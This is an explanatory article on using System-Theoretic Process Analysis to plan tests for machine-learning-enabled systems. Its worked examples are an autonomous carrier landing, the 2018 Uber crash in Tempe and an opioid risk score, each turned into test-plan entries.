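# Using STPA to plan the testing of machine-learning-enabled systems

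## What a test plan covers and how STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm. It starts with how the system is controlled, whereas many older methods start with parts that break. Complex systems have human and software controllers that give commands and receive feedback. STPA treats an accident as a failure of that control, through an unsafe command, missing feedback, or a controller's inaccurate model of the situation. All of these can happen while every component works. Engineers mostly use the results to change a design, but testers can also use them to decide what to test.

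That decision is hardest for a machine-learning-enabled system, in which at least one component (the learned component) got its behaviour from data. Examples of learned components include a neural network that flies an aircraft and a language model that answers an analyst's questions. No programmer wrote the rules that such a component follows, so testers cannot check them line by line, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Testers therefore have to choose what to test. They usually base that choice on the written requirements for each component and standard measures of the model's accuracy, but a plan built that way can miss hazards that come from how the people, software and machines interact.

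### The plan and its stages

Test and evaluation means running a system to collect data, and judging from the data whether the system is fit for its use. The test plan is the document that sets out what the testers will test, under which conditions, with which measures and pass criteria. For US military systems, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the main contents:

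- a summary of the whole test programme, with a master schedule;
- test events for performance, interoperability, reliability and cybersecurity;
- the infrastructure and tools, such as simulations, and a strategy for showing that these tools are themselves sound;
- an estimate of the resources;
- a table, the Integrated Decision Support Key, that sets each coming decision about the programme beside the information it needs.

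That list has no separate item for hazards. Safety appears elsewhere, as one of the certifications a programme must obtain before operational testing and before fielding.

Military testers distinguish developmental from operational testing. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. Testers measure what the system can do, identify its limits and defects, characterise its risks, and report their findings to the engineers and to the officials who manage the purchase. In operational testing, the service members who will use the system try it under conditions as close to a real mission as the testers can arrange. The results inform the decision on whether to produce the system at full rate. Between the two stages, officials hold a readiness review to examine the developmental results and the remaining risks.

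Learned components have made this distinction somewhat less clear. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office counts any test under realistic mission conditions as operational, however early it happens, because a model may behave quite differently in the field than in a laboratory. It also wants training quality assessed on ordinary service members, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews".

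Plans for machine-learning-enabled systems also divide testing by how much of the system is present. In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) distinguish three stages: component, integration and deployment, and post-deployment.

At the component stage, testers evaluate the learned component alone. They run it on data that the developers held back from training and compute figures such as precision (the share of its positive outputs that are right) and recall (the share of real positives that it catches). Often nobody knows the right output for a new input, which testers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing and differential testing are two ways around it. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect. For example, swapping a word for a synonym should not change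 a language processor's output. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several models built for the same job and investigates where they disagree. Combinatorial testing is used when there are too many possible inputs to test, and its test set covers every combination of a small number of input parameters.

At the integration stage, the learned component joins the ordinary software, the hardware and the operators. The Defense Department's digital office says the core things to test at this stage are functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability, and warns that components that work alone can behave unexpectedly together. After deployment, testers watch for drift, the gradual or sudden change in performance as the inputs change or the developers retrain the model. The department therefore wants programmes to keep test teams and tools that they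 might otherwise give up once a system is in service.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues surveyed the literature in 2023 and found a good deal of work on testing the component, but little on the other two stages. They add that practitioners often lack a systematic strategy and fall back on ad hoc testing. The field moves quickly, but in February 2025 the Department of Defense still described a gap in one part of the integration stage. Metrics for how well a person and a machine work as a team were "still evolving", while separate metrics for the person and for the machine were routine.

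The imbalance matters partly because a good component score may not carry over to the system. In a hypothetical case from the department, a detector samples the air for chemical weapons, and the specification or contract rewards a high probability of detection. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, which raises the false-alarm rate. The detector can end up with an excellent detection score but be unusable on a real mission.

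More tests of the same kind do not fully solve the problem either. A classical test design samples a limited number of conditions and interpolates between them, assuming that the system's response varies smoothly. Aircraft engineers know from physics where that assumption fails, for instance near the speed of sound. For most learned components, no theory predicts where the response will change abruptly. The department warns that standard designs therefore make the system look more predictable than it is and miss its worst behaviour. Testers can sample more densely or use adversarial search, in which the result of each test determines the next input. Both take time and money, and the digital office concedes that operational testing cannot cover the whole range of conditions, so planners still need some reason to test some conditions before others.

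### The two Defense Department guidebooks

The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems says testers should join before a formal programme exists and check whether the training and test data represent the intended mission. They should measure average and worst-case performance separately, since the two may need different methods. They should also establish that operators can notice unintended behaviour and stop it. They should have instruments built into the system to show whether it reached a decision for a valid reason or by luck. They should expect to repeat much of this each time the developers retrain the model.

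The list also includes identifying hazards, as part of a risk framework that the department adopts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. However, STPA does not appear in the guidebook's table of contents, list of acronyms or references. One hazard analysis it works through uses a taxonomy by Cummings (2024) to sort the causes of two self-driving-car accidents into failures of oversight, design, maintenance and testing. The taxonomy is useful for sorting causes after an accident, but a planner with no accident to study needs a procedure for finding possible causes.

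Seven months later, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explicitly named STPA as one of six test-planning methods and gave it its own section. The other methods include model metrics, measures of human-autonomy teams and deliberate testing of failure paths. The department argues that STPA extends testing from component failures to "emergent risks stemming from system interactions". The guidebook supports this claim with only one case study, of a flight-test programme, so the comparisons of STPA with other methods are a better basis for judging it.

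The department also gives two limits of STPA. The method is qualitative, so the quality of its results depends heavily on how well the analysts know it and whether people who know the system take part. It also does not directly yield the probability or severity of its findings, so a planner who wants to rank them by risk has to add a risk assessment. The document is guidance that no programme has to follow. Its scope excludes decision aids that take no physical action, so the section on STPA gives no direct advice for a question-answering tool, for example.

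### STAMP and the four steps

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. For example, a household thermostat with its sensor directly above a radiator will switch the heating off in a cold room. The sensor correctly reads the temperature around it, and the switch and boiler work, but the thermostat wrongly assumes that the room is as warm as the air at the sensor. STAMP uses the term "process model" for what a controller, human or software, assumes about the thing it controls. Process models go wrong when feedback is missing, late or misleading, and a controller with a wrong process model can give a harmful command even when it follows its own rules correctly.

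The autonomy guidebook follows the *STPA Handbook* that Leveson and Thomas published in 2018, and sets out four steps.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts list the losses, the outcomes that the stakeholders will not accept, such as a death or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, the system states that lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. Each hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy to prevent it.
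2. Model the control structure. This is a diagram of the controllers and the controlled processes, with the commands that pass down and the feedback that comes back up. People belong in it as much as software does.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that creates a hazard in a given context. It can do so in four ways: by being absent, by being given, by coming too early, too late or out of order, and by stopping too soon or going on too long. The analysts go through the four for each command in the diagram.
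4. Identify the loss scenarios. For each UCA the analysts look for causal accounts of how it could come about, and also for ways in which a safe command might go unexecuted.

The first three steps of STPA don't require knowing how a controller works inside, so an analyst can treat a neural network as a box that might issue any of its commands at any moment. More detail helps in step 4, but much of what the analyst finds there concerns the feedback that reaches a controller, which can be studied without looking inside the network.

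### A carrier landing, worked through

In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas demonstrate the method on an example that John Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created in 2021. The example is an uncrewed aircraft, like the X-47B, that lands on an aircraft carrier among crewed aircraft. The source is a slide deck of diagrams with short labels, so some of the reasoning that connects the labels is inferred. The slides also don't indicate whether the behaviour comes from the real aircraft's software, so the case is best treated as an illustration.

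**Step 1.** The slides begin with the control structure and give no losses or hazards, so the analyst has to supply them. Two obvious losses are the destruction of the aircraft and death or injury on the ship. One hazard is that the aircraft breaks off its approach with too little fuel to make another. A second is that it lands in a crosswind (wind blowing across the landing path) stronger than it can handle. The matching constraints are that the aircraft must not break off an approach without enough fuel for another, and that it must not land in a crosswind beyond its limit. With low fuel and a strong crosswind, the aircraft cannot satisfy both constraints, so somebody has to decide which one takes priority, and when.

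**Step 2.** The control structure has a remote operator at the top, an autonomous controller in the middle and the physical aircraft at the bottom. The controller flies the aircraft and can command a waveoff, which aborts the landing. The operator can request a landing or override the controller to force one.

The feedback is more limited than the commands. The controller receives the aircraft's sideslip at altitude (its sideways motion through the air), but no measurement of the crosswind where it will land. The controller reports low fuel to the operator but sends no information about crosswind. The operator gets a report from a separate source that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable.

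In Step 3, the analyst checks each command against the four types of unsafe control action. In the table, the entries for giving a waveoff command and for not giving a forced landing command come from Bowers and Thomas. The other six illustrate what an analyst might write.

| Type of unsafe control action | Waveoff, by the autonomous controller | Forced landing, by the remote operator |
|---|---|---|
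| Not given | Another aircraft is blocking the deck | Fuel is too low |
| Given | Fuel is too low | Another aircraft is blocking the deck |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The aircraft is already too low to climb away | The controller has already aborted and the aircraft has burned its reserve |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The climb ends before the aircraft is clear of the ship | The override lapses before touchdown and the controller aborts |

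The example follows the two entries from the slides. The aircraft is in danger when the controller orders a waveoff on low fuel and, on the same approach, the operator leaves the landing to the controller. The aircraft need not be lost if the operator overrides the waveoff at once, and leaving the landing to the controller does no harm if the controller lands.

**Step 4** explains why the controller would abort a landing when the aircraft cannot safely make another approach. The controller's process model shows a crosswind too high for landing, and its decision rule is to wave off immediately whenever that is so. The software estimates crosswind from the sideslip at altitude, which is high in this case, and assumes that sideslip at a certain height is about equal to crosswind at the landing site. The designers had considered a direct crosswind measurement redundant. The algorithm also aborts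 before the aircraft has descended far enough for a measurement at lower altitude to correct the estimate.

The slides label the ranking of crosswind against low fuel a "bad permanence assumption", which most likely means that the software treats the crosswind as lasting. Abandoning the approach immediately makes sense if the wind will not drop, but it wastes fuel the aircraft needs if the wind is high only briefly or at one altitude.

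The operator would not step in because they expect the aircraft to land. The fuel is low, which is a reason to land now, the crosswind report is good, and the controller has confirmed the landing, although without taking crosswind into account. The abort comes without warning. The operator's natural reaction is to request the landing again, and the controller will abort again because nothing in its process model has changed. The forced-landing command therefore comes late, if at all, and the fuel runs down in the meantime.

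A loss scenario like this is specific enough for a tester to set up: strong sideslip at altitude, mild wind at the deck, low fuel, and a human operator who sees only what the real operator would see. Each condition is ordinary on its own, and a plan that varies wind, fuel and operator workload in separate tests could run for a long time without combining them. A 2024 proposal describes how to turn such scenarios into entries in a test plan.

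### Why every part can pass

A requirements-based plan for the same aircraft would test each part against its specification. Bowers and Thomas do not claim that each part met its specification, but it seems plausible because nearly all the causes they list are design decisions rather than malfunctions.

The sideslip sensor meets its required accuracy. When testers feed the controller high and low crosswind estimates, it waves off on those above the limit, as required. The data link carries the fuel state to the operator within the required time. Whoever reports the wind on the ground reports it correctly. The operator follows the procedure for requesting a landing and repeats the request after an abort. The slides list gaps in that procedure, but testing whether operators follow it will not reveal them.

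A learned component would not change the result much. Suppose the developers had trained a neural network to estimate crosswind from sideslip and scored it on recorded flights. The wind aloft and the wind at the deck might well agree on most of those flights, so the network would have a small average error. The approaches on which they disagree would be a few rows in the test set. A tester who examined those rows closely would learn that the estimate is sometimes wrong, but not how much fuel remains when that happens or what the operator can see.

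People could find this problem without STPA. An experienced pilot reading the design might object to it within minutes, a long enough series of full-system tests with real operators might expose the problem, and a careful engineer might have required a crosswind measurement in the first place. But the test plan leaves out anything missing from the requirements. The designers had judged the crosswind measurement redundant, so no requirement calls for it, no test checks for it, and each part passes because it meets its specification. The problem is a control-structure hazard, which means it comes from how the controllers, commands and feedback are arranged. It depends on an assumption about the wind that no component is responsible for checking, and on a difference between what the operator knows and what the controller computes.

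## The 2018 Tempe crash: hazards that component tests did not cover

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to supervise it. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for the crash, the system used learned components to detect and classify objects and to predict where they would go.

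The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's recorded data, and its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the fullest account of the crash. The investigators found no relevant mechanical fault, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system never recognised her as a pedestrian, but most of what went wrong after the first detection resulted from how Uber had designed the system and supervised its use.

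### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed how the software labelled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
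| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road.

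Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's measured movement, and only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her required harder braking than the system allowed. The system capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times gravity, and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed.

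Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency response. The pause gave the software time to check that the danger was real, and gave the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. The pause ended 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, too late for the system to avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that situation, the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, with no hard braking to reduce the force of the impact.

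Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. By a rough calculation, braking that began 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph, because the system limited how fast braking could build up. Uber later raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have slowed the car by about 16 mph.

The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and back at the road about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. According to a video service's records, her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time.

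### The control structure

The NTSB's findings contain enough facts to draw a control structure, although the NTSB did not present them as one. The state of Arizona is at the top because it sets the conditions for testing on its roads. Below it, Uber's test managers supervise the operator, who supervises the driving system and can override it. Within the driving system, the perception software sends labels and positions to the planning software, which commands the steering and brakes. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking is a separate controller of the same brakes.

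The first problem was in the feedback from perception to planning. The software lost Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed her label, so the planner's process model showed an obstacle that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. According to that model, the car did not need to brake.

Volvo's system also gave no braking command, because it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing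 organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

The system's only alert to the operator about the emergency came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. She was alone in the car. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, after a new tablet made recording easier. A second person might have seen Herzberg, or noticed that the operator was not watching the road.

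Uber's managers could get feedback on the operators from camera recordings, but rarely used them. The recording from this trip showed the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Managers usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that they had ever reviewed hers.

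Arizona had even less feedback. It did not require an application or a safety plan for tests with a person in the car, so it had no routine way to learn how Uber supervised its operators.

These weaknesses made each other worse. The pause before braking relied on an attentive operator, but the managers had removed the second person and seldom checked whether the remaining operator was paying attention. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Improving the software could therefore have made the operator less likely to catch its remaining errors.

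### Tests that could have exposed the problems

A detection-accuracy test evaluates only the perception software, on recorded scenes. The following tests could have exposed problems that it would miss. They are suggestions based on the NTSB's findings, which did not include such a test plan.

| Problem | Test that could have exposed it | Why detection accuracy would not |
|---|---|---|
| The software discards earlier positions when the label changes | Move a dummy with a bicycle across a closed course, away from a crosswalk, and record the predicted paths | The test scores the labels, but not the path that the planner receives |
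| The system pauses before braking and does not brake hard to soften an impact | Introduce an obstacle too late to avoid and measure the impact speed | The delay comes after detection |
| Volvo's emergency braking is off | Repeat the closed-course tests with Volvo's system on and off | Volvo's system is not part of the component under test |
| The operator gets no alert when the pause begins | Put ordinary operators in a driving simulator and measure how quickly they take over, with and without an early alert | The test has no operator |
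| A lone operator stops watching the road | Record where operators look during full-length shifts, with one and two people in the car | The test has no operator and is too short for attention to fade |
| Managers rarely check recordings | Audit a random sample of shifts and compare the violations found with those that managers knew about | The problem is in how the company supervises its staff |

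An analyst could find the lack of oversight by reading Arizona's rules and checking what information the state required from developers. A test would not be much use for this.

A poor score on a detection-accuracy test might still have prompted Uber's engineers to investigate, if the test data had included enough people pushing bicycles at night. But they would also have needed to examine what the rest of the system did after a wrong label, since the NTSB considers some labelling errors inevitable in a system under development. Driving more miles on the same route was not a reliable substitute either, as Uber's fleet had already completed it about 50,000 times.

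### How accident investigators explained the crash

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against overreliance on automation as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The agency does not assign legal blame.

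Other methods organise the same facts differently. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) applied eight of them to the Tempe crash to choose one for a possible UK road-accident investigation body. One was CAST, a STAMP-based method that *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes as a complement to STPA for working out how an accident happened.

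Only CAST and AcciMap covered every level of the system, from equipment to government. AcciMap charts the links between decisions and events across those levels. Fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures, covered fewer levels and did not adequately show how components interact. STEP, a timeline method, showed clearly what happened when, but left out management and regulation.

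The researchers recommended AcciMap, which they rated as easier to use than the other methods. Their AcciMap chart of the Tempe crash contained 39 decisions, actions and events. They found that CAST took more time and knowledge, and that complex human and organisational factors were harder to fit into it. But CAST has built-in categories for missing feedback, time delays and flawed mental models, while AcciMap does not specifically identify cognitive factors. Those categories may be more useful to a test planner because each one suggests something to measure.

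The ranking is fairly weak evidence about which method is best. The researchers used their own judgment to score the methods on practical criteria such as ease of use, and they found little evidence on whether different analysts would get the same results with most of the methods. Some of their other criteria came from the work of Jens Rasmussen, on which AcciMap is based, and they acknowledge that AcciMap's high score on those criteria is therefore unsurprising.

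They also wrote before the NTSB's final report, using its preliminary report and news coverage. They say that the automation activated the emergency braking, but it did not respond because Uber had disabled it. The final report shows that Uber's system suppressed braking for one second while Volvo's system was switched off. A tester who relied on the earlier account might have tested Volvo's system but missed Uber's one-second suppression of braking.

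### What an earlier STPA might have found

An STPA before the crash would probably have identified several of these problems from the design alone. An analyst would check the braking command against the four types of unsafe control action. They would find the disabled Volvo system and Uber's rule against hard braking when a collision is unavoidable by asking when the command might be absent, and the one-second pause by asking when it might come too late. Asking the same questions about the operator's takeover would lead them to the missing alert and to what happens if the operator is not watching.

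The discarded positions would have been harder to find in advance, because that would have required someone who knew how the perception software handled changes of label. An analyst who treated the software as a black box could still have written a loss scenario in which the planner has the wrong path for a pedestrian, which would be enough to justify a crossing test.

The results would also have depended on what the analysts included in the system. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle, on the assumption that the driver would never be expected to take control. That assumption is reasonable for a finished vehicle, but Uber was testing an unfinished one that relied on a human supervisor. Analysts studying the finished vehicle would have had little reason to consider a distracted operator.

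An STPA can produce a long list of loss scenarios, and the ones that match the crash are easy to pick out in hindsight. Uber's managers would have had to choose among them beforehand, and some of their evidence suggested a different priority. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of them, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of the 37. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of the rear-end crashes, but a team with that record could reasonably have worried more about unnecessary braking than about late braking. STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it would not have shown which problem was more likely.

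Other warnings were available at the time. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, although they checked infrequently. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers. An analyst could have questioned whether one unsupervised person was an adequate backup without foreseeing this particular crash.

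Uber's later simulation has a similar hindsight problem. The company reported that its September 2018 software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. But the engineers had changed the software after the crash, so the simulation is better evidence that they addressed this scenario than that they would have handled an unfamiliar one. STPA would be tested more fairly if analysts wrote down their scenarios before the tests and others compared them with what the testers found.

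## The 2024 proposal to build test plans from an STPA

*STPA for Contextualizing Test and Evaluation Planning of Machine-Learning Enabled Systems* proposes a way for testers to turn written scenarios into tests. Edgar Jatho of the US Naval Academy and Logan Mailloux, Eugene Williams, Patrick McClure and Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School presented it at a European workshop on STAMP in 2024. The only published version seems to be an abstract of about three pages in the workshop's book of abstracts, EuroSTAMP (2024). The abstract explains the idea and gives one example, but contains no complete test plan and no test results.

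Most of the detail is in two earlier papers by largely the same group. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) extended that analysis and added a second, of facial recognition in police work.

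### The idea and its example

The proposal is meant to solve two problems. Nobody can describe concisely what a learned component does, so testers struggle to decide which test cases would be enough. And when testers find a hazard, developers cannot simply correct the rule that causes it, because the component does not follow rules that someone wrote.

The researchers argue that current practice handles both problems poorly. Component measures, such as accuracy or robustness to altered inputs, describe the model in isolation. Reviews of the whole system can find hazards, but often don't identify specific changes for developers to make.

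The 2024 proposal uses facial recognition as its example. Police software compares a photograph of a suspect with a database of identified faces, and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Neither the accuracy figures that supporters of these tools cite nor the wrongful arrests that critics cite help a developer decide where to set the threshold.

The researchers would judge the system by what happens after a match. Under their acceptance test, it is suitable for referring matches to police if its false match rate is low enough that officer training can prevent unfounded detentions. They add a design requirement that officers receive the matched photograph so they can compare the faces themselves.

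This is a better criterion than accuracy alone, but applying it requires a test to measure how many false matches trained officers catch. The abstract reports no such test. It names passive sonar and the navigation of an uncrewed vessel as pilot cases but does not describe what the analysts found.

### From a loss to an entry in the plan

The abstract does not include a template for a test plan. One way to fill in the procedure is to trace a single loss through the STPA to a hazard, an unsafe control action, a loss scenario and a safety constraint, and then write a plan entry. The entry gives a test level, conditions, a measure, a pass criterion and a control to add if the test fails.

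The loss scenario supplies the test conditions, because it describes the information each controller has at the time. The constraint determines what to measure, usually how often the system violates it. Stakeholders decide how strict the pass criterion should be based partly on the severity of the loss.

The test level depends on where the scenario takes place, and is one of the three stages that Chandrasekaran and colleagues distinguish. A wrong output from the learned component can be tested at component level, but a person's reaction to that output needs an integration test. Harm that takes months to appear needs monitoring after deployment.

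The last part of the entry addresses the problem of fixing a learned component, because the control can be outside the model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a paper on safety engineering for machine learning, includes technical safeguards, such as input checks, and human oversight among the controls that can enforce a constraint. Choosing the control before the test also makes it harder for a team to explain away a bad result.

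In the same EuroSTAMP volume, Grötschelová, Lališ and Guskova describe a Czech project that made a similar translation, combining loss scenarios and constraints into questions for auditing organisations that train aircrew. They tried the questions during a routine audit by the Czech Civil Aviation Authority and reached conclusions consistent with the authority's own. This suggests the translation is workable, but they tested it on only a few cases, and agreement with experienced auditors doesn't show that it finds problems the auditors would miss.

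### A risk score for prescription opioids

Every US state has a prescription drug monitoring programme, which aims to reduce addiction, misuse and overdoses. Many programmes use a learned component to calculate a risk score for each patient, and require doctors and pharmacists to consider the score before they prescribe or dispense certain drugs. Jatho and colleagues confirmed in 2022 that at least 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) used such a score.

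Their STPA took two weeks. The team had five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert, but no access to a real scoring system or its data. They worked from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal requirements and published research on similar models. They grouped about 30 losses into five categories and identified ten hazards. They analysed two of the seven main control loops in their diagram and found 13 unsafe control actions. Because a score cannot stop too soon, they replaced the usual question about duration with whether the score could be too low or too high.

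The table follows one chain through their analysis. The loss, the hazard and the pressures on prescribers come from the 2022 paper. The wording of the unsafe control action, the details of the scenario and the constraint are illustrative.

| Step | Prescription score |
|---|---|
| Loss | A patient suffers injury or disability, including from untreated pain |
| Hazard | A patient who needs treatment loses access to it |
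| Unsafe control action | A prescriber stops a treatment that the patient needs |
| Loss scenario | The score wrongly flags a patient with chronic pain. The prescriber doesn't know how often flags are wrong and assumes that the patient is misusing the drug. The programme also tracks the average score of the prescriber's patients, so keeping this one looks bad. |
| Safety constraint | A prescriber must not stop treatment because of a flag without assessing the patient independently |

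The software can work as designed throughout this scenario. The prescriber's process model of the patient is wrong, and the programme's monitoring gives the prescriber a reason not to check it.

A tester could turn the scenario into the following entry. The pass criterion is again an example, and in practice the stakeholders would have to choose it.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Test level | Integration, with prescribers using their normal software |
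| Conditions | Simulated patients with chronic pain and no misuse, each with a flag for some prescribers and without one for others. Appointments have their normal length, and half the prescribers have received a warning letter about their prescribing. |
| Measure | The share of these patients whose treatment prescribers stop without an independent assessment |
| Pass criterion | The share is at most 2 percentage points higher with a flag than without one |
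| Control to add if the test fails | Require an assessment before treatment can stop, tell prescribers how often flags are right, or stop counting patients' scores against them |

Prescribers sometimes stop treatment for reasons other than the flag. Without the comparison in which no flag is shown, testers would wrongly attribute those decisions to the score.

### What happens after a flag

A component test of the same score would look quite different. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients are at risk of opioid misuse. The score has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 90 of the 100 patients at risk and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%, even though the score classifies about 95% of all patients correctly.

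These figures measure how often the score is wrong, but not how many people it harms. If prescribers stop treatment for 5% of the wrongly flagged patients because of the flag, about 25 people lose treatment they need, and if they stop it for 40%, 198 people do.

| Specificity | False flags | Patients harmed if prescribers stop treatment for 5% | Patients harmed if prescribers stop treatment for 40% |
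|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 495 | 25 | 198 |
| 98% | 198 | 10 | 79 |

A more accurate score reduces harm with both kinds of prescriber. But the less accurate score, used by careful prescribers, harms fewer people than the more accurate score used by prescribers who react strongly to a flag. A component test would still rank the more accurate score higher.

The calculation also shows how an integration test could set a requirement for the component. Suppose the stakeholders will accept at most 20 patients per 10,000 losing treatment this way. If prescribers stop treatment for 5% of false flags, the score can produce at most 400 false flags, which requires a specificity of about 96%. If they stop treatment for 40%, it can produce at most 50, which requires a specificity of about 99.5%. Testers could measure the prescribers' reactions with made-up scores before the developers finish the model.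 They would need to repeat the test later, because prescribers may trust flags more as the score improves.

A correct flag can also cause harm, even though a sensitivity test counts it as a success. A prescriber might respond by ending treatment for a patient who is at risk, and Jatho and colleagues warn that such patients may turn to illegal drugs without a doctor's or pharmacist's oversight.

Test results also depend on the label that testers use for a correct answer. The 2022 analysis found that these scores were publicly justified as a way to prevent overdoses and addiction, but that the model was trained to reduce drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs. If the test data uses the same objective, a score can pass while doing little to prevent overdoses. A plan could therefore include a component test that compares the scores with later overdoses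 and diagnoses of addiction.

The researchers go further and argue that the programmes could increase deaths by driving patients away from treatment. They point out that overdose deaths kept rising as opioid prescribing and diversion fell. That fits their scenario but is weak evidence for it, because illicit fentanyl became much more common over the same years.

Real scores may perform worse than the one in the illustration. Jatho and colleagues cite work by Angela Kilby, who tested models built on the same kinds of data as the most widely used scores. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true cases, and this group contained 37% of all true cases. Flagging the top 1% of 10,000 patients would therefore produce 100 flags, 11 of them correct, and miss about 19 true cases.

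### Whether the tests are sufficient

The EuroSTAMP abstract makes the strong claim that linking component tests to the context of use "sidesteps" two difficulties, including being unable to tell whether a set of test cases is sufficient.

This is partly true when a control outside the learned component can enforce the constraint by itself. Suppose the clinic's software will not record the end of a treatment until a second clinician has assessed the patient. A false flag then cannot end the treatment on its own, however inaccurate the score is. For this hazard, testers need to test the software lock, which is much simpler than the model, and check that the second clinician doesn't just agree with the flag. They no longer need to find every kind of patient that the score gets wrong.

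But the lock does not protect the 10 at-risk patients whom the score misses, because it only applies when someone tries to stop treatment. Testers still need a good sample of cases to find out which patients the score misses and why. The sufficiency problem remains for any hazard that depends directly on the model's output.

Each scenario also has many versions. Many different patient records could produce a false flag, and prescribers might react differently to an elderly cancer patient than to a young man with an arrest record. Passing one test therefore does not cover every version of its scenario. STPA does not determine how many runs would be enough, which is a statistical question.

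More generally, suppose a plan has a test for every scenario in the analysis and the system passes them all. To conclude that the system is safe enough to use, the testers must also assume that:

- the control structure describes the real system;
- the analysts listed all the important scenarios;
- each test represents the range of situations in its scenario;
- the pass criteria are strict enough, given how often each scenario occurs.

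Tracing tests to hazards does not establish any of these, but the proposal does break the question of whether testing is sufficient into smaller ones. This is useful because doctors and patients can have an informed argument about whether a false flag could end someone's treatment, while it is hard to know where to begin with "have we tested enough inputs?"

### Finding hazards with no test

Tracing is easier to justify as a way to check the plan itself. If a manager wants to cut a test to save money, the testers can show which loss the test relates to. When developers retrain the score, the testers can look up which entries depend on it. They can also start from the hazards and look for any that have no test.

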